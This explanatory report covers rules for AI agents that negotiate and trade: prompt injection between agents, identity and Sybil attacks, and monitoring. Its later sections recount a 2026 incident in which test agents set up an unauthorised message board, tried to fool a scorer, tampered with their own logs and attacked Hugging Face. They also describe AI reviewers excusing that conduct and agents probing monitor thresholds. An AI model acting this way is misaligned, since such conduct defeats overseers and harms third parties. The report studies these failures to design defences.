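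OpenAI reaches a similar result through its "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this framework settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A counterparty's agent is normally none of these. In the first version of the Model Spec, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI already told models to treat instructions in attachments and tool outputs as information.

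This rule protects the agent's own principal. In a prompt injection, one party hides commands in text that another party's agent reads, hoping the agent will carry them out. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the tactics that worked between AI negotiators in ways that ordinary negotiation theory does not fully explain. NDTV Profit, relaying a Financial Times report, describes an agent that used prompt injection to try to get confidential information from another agent.

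An agent cannot ignore every request from the other side. "Send the signed form by Friday" may be a reasonable condition of sale. The agent has to treat the request as a proposal and work out whether its principal would accept it.

### When to consult the principal, and when to report

One agent in Project Deal made deals without anyone's approval and bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic does not recommend this degree of independence for real use.

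In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew what their principals wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this good for such a short chat, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded. An agent that follows every rule of fair dealing can still choose the wrong book if it knows too little about its principal's tastes.

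More questions would help, but each one takes up time the agent was meant to save. Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but says that unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks make it less useful. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is still considering how often negotiating agents should consult a person. US lawyers let the client decide whether to settle a case. A similar rule for agents would require them to check with a person just before committing to a deal, the point at which autonomy helped most in the Harvard Business Review simulation. A spending threshold would be a reasonable compromise. Agents could make small purchases without approval but would need it for large or irreversible ones.

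Reporting other agents is harder to regulate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) cites estimates by METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and roughly 700 took part in a later attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If all 700 had used the board, about 500 other users stayed out of the attack. A duty to report would be aimed at agents like them, since an early warning from even one could have alerted the people in charge.

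A duty to report works only if someone receives the report. When Anthropic set 45 agents to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects, it asked them to review one another's findings and gave a separate arbiter agent the final decision, so an agent that caught a bad finding knew where to take it. Agents from different companies often have no such arbiter, and a report may reveal confidential information or be used to harm a competitor. The American lawyers' rules address these problems by requiring reports only of serious violations and exempting what a lawyer learned in confidence from a client. An agent's duty could start out even narrower, requiring it only to tell its own principal, who would then decide whether to inform a platform or the authorities.

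Agents that look for misconduct everywhere would also be poor trading partners. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is considering how agents can judge the reliability of other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious of them.

### Who should write the rules

Developers can act fastest, because they can train rules into a model. Every company that uses the model then gets those rules, including small firms that would never write their own. But a developer's rules apply only to its own models. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. The company expects to revise the text and admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. A counterparty that has read the constitution therefore knows how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, but cannot be sure that it will behave that way.

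Anthropic also generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Judgment works better in unforeseen situations, and the poor results of the rigid protocol in the Harvard Business Review simulation lend this some support. However, rules are more useful between agents that do not know each other, because they can predict what a rule requires and point to a breach. Anthropic accepts that firm commitments make sense where their absence would invite manipulation, and bargaining with unknown agents seems a clear example.

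In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose adapting to AI agents some legal duties that courts and professions have long interpreted, including reasonable care towards the public, a ban on lying, and loyalty to the principal. Anthropic seems to be considering a similar approach. NDTV Profit, citing people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, reports that the company has asked law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes, as part of work on what it calls "negotiating norms". Anthropic declined to comment.

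Lawyers are a useful comparison because they also serve one side and have duties to the other. The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because a lawyer who lies may lose the right to practise, while an agent has no career to protect. Legal standards such as "reasonable care" also rely on a shared sense of what is reasonable. Developers would have to turn these standards into training examples, and two developers could do so very differently.

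Agents could also work out standards among themselves. Vivek Nallur and Rem Collier argued for this in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-Agent Software Systems* (2019) and outlined one possible mechanism. Most attempts to build ethics into machines assume a single agent whose designer knows the right principles in advance. Nallur and Collier expected that several agents would increasingly share responsibility, and thought that standards emerging from their interaction would suit such cases better.

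Agreement would let agents adapt to situations that no designer considered, but the people affected may have no part in it. For example, two sellers' agents could sincerely agree that undercutting each other is unfair, which would make them a cartel. Such standards could also carry the collective biases that Ashery and colleagues observed. This approach seems safest for details that don't affect outsiders, such as how long an offer stays open. Rules that protect third parties need to come from someone accountable to those parties.

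### Whether fair dealing costs the principal

All of this assumes that agents will follow a code even if their principals could do better without it. Whether this is a real problem depends on how much principals lose when their agents act fairly, and the experimental results differ on that.

Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. The first two involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, while NDTV Profit puts the total at more than 180,000. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

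Warm agents reached agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points and created more joint value. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. Warm agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down. MIT Sloan's press release, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, simplifies this result. The finding is also a correlation, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

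In Project Deal, orders to bargain hard had no significant effect. The one apparent benefit was that aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but Anthropic attributed almost all of that difference to their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect.

In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to NDTV Profit, agents told to negotiate ruthlessly did slightly better, while cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one. This was generous, but the principal bore the loss and may never have agreed to it. The choice of model again made more difference than the instructions.

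EconoTimes reports a similar tension in organisations made up of AI agents. Across 12 simulated consulting and software tasks, Anthropic found that these organisations got better business scores but did worse on ethics.

Part of the disagreement arises because friendliness and fairness are different. An agent can be pleasant and still insist on its price, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues treated warmth and dominance as separate traits. A code that demands courtesy should cost principals little or nothing, and a rule that agents refuse a counterparty's orders protects their principals. Rules place a greater burden on principals when they require an agent to reveal a defect, accept a less profitable deal or spend time reporting misconduct that harms someone else.

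A made-up example shows when the expensive rules would survive. A seller values an item at 80 and a buyer values it at 120, so a deal creates 40 to share. Two fair agents always agree and get 20 each. When a hard bargainer deals with a fair agent, the hard bargainer gets 26 and the fair agent gets 14. Two hard bargainers split the 40 equally when they agree, but they agree only 60% of the time, so each averages 12.

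| | Facing a fair agent | Facing a hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| A fair agent earns | 20 | 14 |
| A hard bargainer earns | 26 | 12 |

If all other agents bargain fairly, an agent that switches to hard bargaining raises its earnings from 20 to 26, so some agents will abandon a voluntary code. Others will keep following it, because an agent facing hard bargainers earns 14 by being fair and only 12 by bargaining hard. The market settles when a quarter of the agents are fair. Agents then earn 15.5 on average, well below the 20 they would earn if all followed the code.

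The result depends heavily on how often hard bargainers fail to agree with one another. If they closed more than 70% of these deals, hard bargaining would do better against everyone and the fair agents would disappear. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding on breakdowns suggests that hard bargaining loses deals, at least with the small model they used. Better models may learn to bargain hard without losing deals, which would make a voluntary code harder to sustain.

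Erosion could also be slow. The people in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker agent represented them, so they might not notice if a fair agent got them worse deals. But a company that runs thousands of negotiations a week would notice the difference.

A rule binding all agents would remove the disadvantage if someone enforced it. Without such a rule, agents could be fair only to those that are fair in return. In the example, a conditional agent of this kind earns 20 from others like it and 12 from hard bargainers, which now earn 12 from every agent. It never does worse than the hard bargainers, and it does better if it meets another conditional agent. Anthropic's conditional courtesy follows the same logic on a smaller scale.

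This only works if an agent can recognise a fair counterparty before the deal closes. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that would verify a user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Such a document would have to leave out the principal's price limit, because a counterparty that knew the limit could hold out for it. A signature can prove who issued the document, but not that the agent will follow the rules in it.

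## Identifying agents and the people behind them

Signed instructions help a counterparty only if it can find out who signed them. Most other safeguards also depend on identifying agents or the people behind them. A platform that bans a dishonest agent has to recognise it when it returns. A regulator that caps a company's market share has to know which agents belong to the company, and someone investigating a cartel has to know whether ten selling agents work for ten sellers or one. Reid and colleagues therefore class identity, along with logging, as a "foundational control" that other controls rely on. They also want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for every agent.

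At present, there is often no way to tell an agent's actions from those of the person using it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents. If an agent logs in as Alice and orders a thousand chairs, the records show that Alice ordered them, and neither the supplier nor her employer can tell whether she did. The problem gets worse when many agents contribute to one result, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands".

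### How an identity scheme works

Suppose a bakery's agent wants to buy flour from a mill's agent. The bakery's agent has a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs messages with the secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The mill's agent sends a random number and asks the bakery's agent to sign and return it. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old reply.

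Many agents carry a weaker credential, an API key or bearer token. This is a string of characters that works for anyone who presents it. NIST warns that such strings do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Even a proper key shows only that it is held by the same agent as before, whose model or code someone may have changed since. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking both the identity and the claims at every critical operation. An altered agent would then fail the check.

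The next step links the key to a principal. An issuer, perhaps a bank or a company register, confirms that the bakery exists and that it authorised the agent. The issuer then signs a credential containing the agent's public key, the bakery's name, an expiry date and the limits of the agent's authority, such as flour orders of up to $500.

The bakery also enters the agent in a registry, where others can look up its key and check whether its credential is still valid. A registry can help agents find one another too. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) includes an "Agent Naming Service" that lets an agent search for others by what they can do.

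Before accepting the order, the mill's agent checks the bakery agent's signature, the issuer's signature, the spending limit and the registry entry. If any check fails, it refuses the order or passes it to a person. Even if all the checks succeed, it still has to trust the issuer, because a careless issuer would give a credential to anyone who claimed to be the bakery.

If a thief steals the key, the issuer revokes the credential. Counterparties that don't check the registry will keep accepting it until it expires, so a credential that lasts ten minutes gives a thief much less time to misuse it than one that lasts a year.

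The bakery's agent may create three subagents to get quotes from different mills. Each one needs its own key and a credential signed by the parent, so that a mill can trace it back to the bakery. If the issuer revokes the parent's credential, the subagents' credentials must lapse too. Reid and colleagues say that a new agent should generally get only a subset of its parent's permissions. For budgets, someone must also keep a running total, because a parent with a $500 limit could give each subagent a $400 limit, and together they could spend $1,200.

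Websites have used keys and signed certificates for decades, so the cryptography is the most reliable part of a scheme for identifying agents. The scheme is more likely to fail at the issuer's check of the principal's identity or in long chains of subagents.

### Three false friends

A Sybil attack shows why an agent's link to its principal matters more than its key. Suppose agents on a marketplace rate each other from one to five stars after every deal, and a dishonest supplier registers four agents, A, B, C and D. D cheats a customer, who gives it one star. A, B and C then each buy something trivial from D and give it five stars, which raises its average to 4.0. A buyer's agent that requires an average of at least 4 pays D $2,000 in advance, and the goods never arrive.

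All four agents have valid keys, and nobody has forged a signature. But if the buyer's agent could see that A, B, C and D all act for the same supplier, it would discard the three friendly ratings, leaving only the one-star rating.

The supplier could respond by setting up three more companies, one for each false customer. Identity checks make this more expensive, though still possible. If it costs $20 to get a new principal through the issuer's checks, three false customers cost $60. That would deter a $50 fraud but not a $2,000 one, so markets with large deals need stricter checks.

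An agent with a bad record can also drop its identity and return with a new one. Reid and colleagues note that reputation systems depend on persistent identity for this reason. Attaching the record to the principal prevents this, because the supplier's next agent would inherit the one-star rating. The solution is blunt, though, because a company that replaces a bad agent with a good one would still keep the old ratings for a while.

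An agent can earn its reputation honestly and then cheat when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". No identity scheme prevents this, but with one in place the victim would at least know whom to pursue.

### Who was on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had almost none of these checks. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz told Moltbook's operator that anyone could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could have registered millions more with a simple program, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. People could also post as agents, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was actually an AI.

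These figures come from the site's own records, so they are better evidence than its public claims. But the 17,000 are owner accounts, and one person may have had several, so there could be fewer people than accounts. The average also doesn't show whether a few owners controlled most of the agents.

Agents on Moltbook could vote on posts and earn "karma", a reputation score, so the number of agents per owner mattered. If each owner had only one vote, the 1.5 million agents could have cast at most about 17,000 votes on a post.

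The researchers also found the access token of every registered agent. An attacker could have used these tokens to post and send messages as any agent, including those with a lot of karma. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the tokens as effectively an agent's proof of identity, and argues that weak verification and poor key management made large-scale impersonation possible. Owners could plausibly have denied writing any of their agent's posts, since anyone with the token could have written them.

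Wiz edited an existing post to prove that outsiders could. Wiz concluded that the flaw raised doubts about all posts, votes and karma scores from that period. Moltbook's operator closed the holes in a little over three hours. The case is good evidence that unchecked identities multiply when they are free to create, but weaker evidence about commerce, where sellers want to be paid and have more reason to check who is buying.

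### What exists so far

The main public effort in the United States is a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and is separate from NIST's wider inquiry into agent security. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes adapting existing standards to agents. These include OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password; SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software; and SCIM, which could create, update and revoke agents' identities across systems.

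Booth and colleagues also asked for advice on basic problems, including how to manage agents' keys and how to bind an agent's identity to a person's. They limited the initial work to agents inside companies. This was a reasonable place to start, but it left out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a company most needs to identify.

The project has since widened. In October, Booth (2026), two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles followed more than 600 responses to the February paper and cover consumers' agents as well as companies'. Under these principles, every agent has its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is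 minimal, temporary and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions.

NIST has so far produced principles and questions for agent identity, but no tested system. It accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide with worked examples. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "soliciting comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.) NCCoE had not yet written a draft project description.

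Payment companies have a more immediate reason to act, because shops need to distinguish a customer's agent from a bot testing stolen cards. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, uses a "mandate", a signed record of what the user authorised, such as one pair of running shoes for under $100.

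The mandate addresses a gap left by a valid key. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* covers a 2026 conference where Dominic Forrest of iProov discussed agents that can show a valid passkey although nobody has verified what the user wanted them to do. Frances Zelazny of Prove added that credit cards are not strongly bound to an identity, so a card payment is weak evidence of who sent the agent. Their points are sound, though both speakers work for companies that sell identity checks.

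A card network can run a single directory because it already decides who may use its cards. Agents that trade elsewhere may need several registries that recognise one another. Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, proposes a small shared index that points to records held elsewhere. The bakery could stay listed in its trade association's registry, and the index would direct the mill's agent there to find a signed description of the bakery's agent. NANDA's designers said in 2025 that their architecture would allow revocation in under a second.

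The main problem with federated registries is that they may check principals differently, and speed would not solve it. If one registry verifies company records and another accepts any email address, a Sybil attacker will use the second. Registries would have to agree on minimum checks, or counterparties would have to give less weight to identities from lax registries.

### Privacy and dependence on one provider

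If a public list named the principal behind every agent, sellers could work out what a person buys and from whom, and a company would reveal its plans when its agent asked about warehouses in a new city.

A registry can avoid much of this by disclosing only part of what it records. To catch the false friends, the buyer's agent needed to know only that four agents had the same principal, not the principal's name. The registry could give each principal one code per market, so all the bakery's agents would carry one code when buying flour and another when renting premises. Counterparties could discard duplicate ratings without learning who the bakery was, and they could not match the two codes without the registry's help. If a deal went wrong, a court could order the registry to release the name.

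*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* goes further with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues give the example of certifying that a buyer has sufficient funds without disclosing the account balance. A person can benefit from knowing that she is talking to a machine even if she doesn't know who owns it. California's Bot Disclosure Act, mentioned in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), requires automated agents to identify themselves when they deal with people online.

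All of these methods protect privacy only if the registry's data stays secret. A flaw in Moltbook's registry exposed the private email addresses of agents' owners. Storing the links between agents and people in one place makes that place worth attacking, and makes it very important who runs it.

A dominant identity provider could also abuse its position by charging high fees, favouring its own agents or refusing to register a competitor's agents. A scheme meant to guard against dominance would then have become a source of it. If agents controlled the provider, this would be infrastructure capture.

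Open standards let a company that dislikes one issuer take its agents to another without rebuilding them, so NIST's preference for existing standards also benefits competition. But the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out that the costs of complying with agent security standards fall harder on smaller firms. Cheaper checks for agents that make only small purchases would ease this burden, though they would also make small Sybil attacks cheaper.

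### Unregistered, stolen and rented identities

Some agents will stay outside any registration scheme, because fraudsters don't want to register and hobbyists can run agents at home without asking anyone. The usual answer is to keep registration voluntary and rely on counterparties to treat unregistered agents with more caution, for example by demanding payment in advance. But a shop that does this may lose customers to less cautious shops, so the pressure to register will be weak until many shops insist on it.

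It will also fail against agents that pass as people. NIST observes that a business may struggle to tell a customer from the customer's agent if the two share a password. It concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way to use an agent is also the easy way. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials that can be bound to users' identities. In August 2026, NIST described that work as still in its early phases.

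The damage from theft is easier to limit, because short-lived credentials and fresh signatures already reduce what a thief can do. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

However, an attacker who can trick the agent doesn't need its key. If a prompt injection persuades the bakery's agent to order flour for someone else, the signature on the order is still genuine. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, because a program with real authority uses that authority for the wrong party. Tight limits on the agent's authority reduce the loss. The bakery could also approve every order by hand, but NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts until the users accept one.

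Rented identities are the hardest to deal with because the owner cooperates. Someone with a clean record could let a stranger's agents trade under his name for a fee, and every key, credential and registry entry would be valid. Holding the owner responsible for what those agents do would deter people with something to lose, but perhaps not someone who is already broke. A registry could also limit the number of agents per principal. At Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner, an attacker who wanted 1,000 agents would need 12 names, while a limit of five would force him to rent 200. That raises his costs and the chance that one of the 200 owners reports him. Otherwise, only the agents' behaviour would expose him, for instance if agents with 200 different owners kept praising the same few sellers.

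## Monitoring a population of agents

None of the 200 owners in that scheme would notice anything wrong, because each would see only a few good reviews from its own agents. Only someone who could compare the reviews of all 1,000 agents, such as the marketplace, would see the pattern.

Reid and colleagues warn that a company's controls can't catch failures like this, because the company sees only its own agents' dealings. If twenty companies' purchasing agents start to rely on the same outside adviser, each company sees one new supplier but not the adviser's influence over the whole market.

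Population-level monitoring is meant to close this gap by combining records from many agents. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed a way to do this in a market for agents but have not tested it.

### From separate logs to one graph

The first step is to log who contacted whom, when and for what purpose. Tomašev and colleagues also want the log to include prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's environment, so that an investigator can trace a harmful outcome back through several agents to the decision that caused it. To reveal tampering, each entry would contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry would change its fingerprint, which would then no longer match the copy stored in the next entry.

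This protects an entry only once it is in the log. If an agent misreports what it did, the log preserves the false report. Companies will also hesitate to show their prompts to competitors. A reasonable compromise would be to share only the record of who dealt with whom, and to hand over the contents when an alarm justifies it.

The monitor then turns the log into a graph. Each point stands for an agent, and a line joins any two agents that interacted in a given week, with a thicker line for more traffic. Owners can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can act through subagents, so the monitor has to decide which points represent the same agent.

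By comparing the graph from week to week, the monitor can look for signs of concentration or coordination. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several:

- a few agents that handle most of the traffic or use most of the computing power;
- the stable, tightly connected clusters already mentioned;
- a sudden jump in the problems a group can solve, especially if it is also gaining resources and coordinating more closely;
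- a sharp rise in the rate at which agents trade, create new agents or build new tools.

When one of these passes a threshold, the market responds in stages. It might first slow down particular agents or charge them more per transaction, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity. Analysts review any halt, and trading resumes in full only after they have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

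### When one agent carries most of the traffic

Suppose six companies each run one agent, A to F. In week 1, every pair of agents exchanges 10 messages. By week 4, B to F send almost all their messages through A. Each message counts for both agents involved, so the shares in the table add up to 200%.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between A and each other agent | 10 | 26 |
| Messages between any other two agents | 10 | 2 |
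| Total messages | 150 | 150 |
| Share of messages involving A | 33% | 87% |
| Share involving B (or C, D, E, F) | 33% | 23% |
| Messages that don't involve A | 100 | 20 |

The total number of messages hasn't changed, so an alarm based on volume would not go off. B's owner can see that its agent now handles 34 messages instead of 50, and that most of them involve A. But it can't see that C, D, E and F have almost stopped talking to one another as well. The graph clearly shows this and how little contact would remain if A shut down.

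A human reviewer still has to find out why this happened. A may just be good at translating between systems that don't work well together, in which case the other agents had a sensible reason to choose it. The reviewer would want to know whether the other agents can still reach each other directly, whether A passes on messages or gives orders, and who owns A.

A's owner could also hide the change by splitting the work equally among three agents. Each would then take part in about 29% of messages, less than A's share in week 1. The monitor would catch this only if it had information linking all three to the same principal.

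### What 1,200 agents did together

The main real-world case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board.

Staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI set the period, supplied the data and could redact the report, though the investigators took no payment beyond free use of its models. Their counts leave out the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

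Most of the agents on the board were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' common aim was to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check their methods. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

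OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers days earlier, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One reluctant volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." This matters for monitoring because fines and bans deter an agent only if it protects its own results, and these agents often didn't.

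A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Most of the 500 or so board users who stayed out were therefore probably not on the board when the attack started, which would leave far fewer than 500 potential whistleblowers.

### Leaders, conventions and roles

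One agent did take a leading role. It joined the board about ten hours after another agent had started it, with a much larger budget, and took over the first agent's notes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. The agents it chose often delegated parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about a sixth to a half.

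A monitor that counted only direct messages would have underestimated the leader on the board, which had much of its influence through intermediaries. Agent A in the example stood out because everyone wrote to it. To measure indirect influence, a monitor has to read the content of messages and follow assignments from one agent to the next.

The leader did not dominate the others, however. Different agents coordinated the attack itself, and most participants seem to have joined without orders. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

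It is also unclear whether the attack depended on its coordinators. The eleven most important ones had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack then faded. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, and nobody has established why.

Agents on the board also developed their own conventions. They gave themselves names, agreed on labels for questions and replies, and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and the practice spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys for signing messages.

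These conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead. OpenAI found agents complaining that others had ignored their requests to pause.

Experiments by Ashery and colleagues and by Riedl also produced conventions and roles that nobody had assigned, but the setups were much simpler. Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for picking the same name. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds. In Riedl's experiments, groups of agents played a guessing game in which they could not talk and learned only how the group had done.

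The experiments are better evidence that conventions can arise without a leader, because the researchers controlled what each agent could see. The Hugging Face agents had more in common from the start. About 95% ran on the same model, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging resulted from this training.

Agents can keep habits of this kind even after losing the tools they used for them. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board in the first week of July, without its incident leaders realising what it was. Within days, agents running on a model that had trained while that board existed built a new one.

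### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI should have found this easier to detect than most companies would. It ran every agent, held the logs and had not allowed these agents any contact, so a graph of their contacts should have had no lines. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board.

It had also received several warnings. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the alert of 27 June.

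| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff fixed the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
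| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had received three warnings before it began and discovered its own role a week after it ended. Staff treated the early July alert as a security fault in one service. They removed the agents' access but did not grasp the importance of the messages the agents had sent each other.

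Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, but it did not know who. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen login credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and comparing their records helped establish the connection.

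OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using lessons from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence that they would catch a different incident.

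OpenAI has since made these monitors compulsory for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Under that rule, uncertainty about an alert as severe as the one on 27 June would have been a reason to stop.

### More than people can review

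Such a rule works only if severe alerts are rare. Suppose a marketplace handles a million interactions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, which makes 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to dismiss, the marketplace needs 21 full-time reviewers for the false alarms alone, and they may become careless long before they reach a real alert. The marketplace could set the monitor to flag fewer interactions, but it would then miss more real problems.

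The investigation of the attack had a similar problem, even though the events were already over. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a few characters of text). A person would need 22 working days to read just the 63,000 ordinary messages at ten seconds each, and the three investigators had six days on site. Agents may also come to communicate in ways that people cannot read at all.

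The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records.

More worryingly, the AI reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

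GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Using a different model as the monitor would help somewhat, but different models often make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones, but say that researchers need to understand the safety implications better as the stronger systems approach general intelligence.

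AI monitors will also be less useful between companies. OpenAI could search its agents' private reasoning for the intention to cheat, but the operator of a marketplace can usually read only the messages that other companies' agents send, and an agent planning something harmful can send ordinary messages.

### Thresholds that agents learn to avoid

Agents that know a fixed threshold can stay just below it. If a market reviews any agent involved in more than half of all messages, an agent can avoid review by stopping at 49%. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, for instance by spacing out bursts of transactions so as not to trigger an automatic halt.

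The July incident offers some evidence that agents adapt to the checks they expect. In at least 20% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, which all seemed to be small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to deceive people. But people rely on the same records, so logs need to come from a system that the agents can't alter.

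Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the indicators secret and changing them over time, much as financial auditors don't announce what they will examine. Agents that share what they learn would soon discover secret indicators that never changed. Suppose a marketplace halts any agent that sends more than a certain number of messages an hour, and the secret limit is somewhere between 1 and 1,000. One agent tries 500. If the marketplace halts it, the next tries 250, and if not, 750. Ten attempts are enough to find the exact limit. If the marketplace picks a new limit at random every day, that knowledge is useless the next day. Agents could still avoid being halted by staying far below any likely limit, but that is the behavior the limit is meant to produce.

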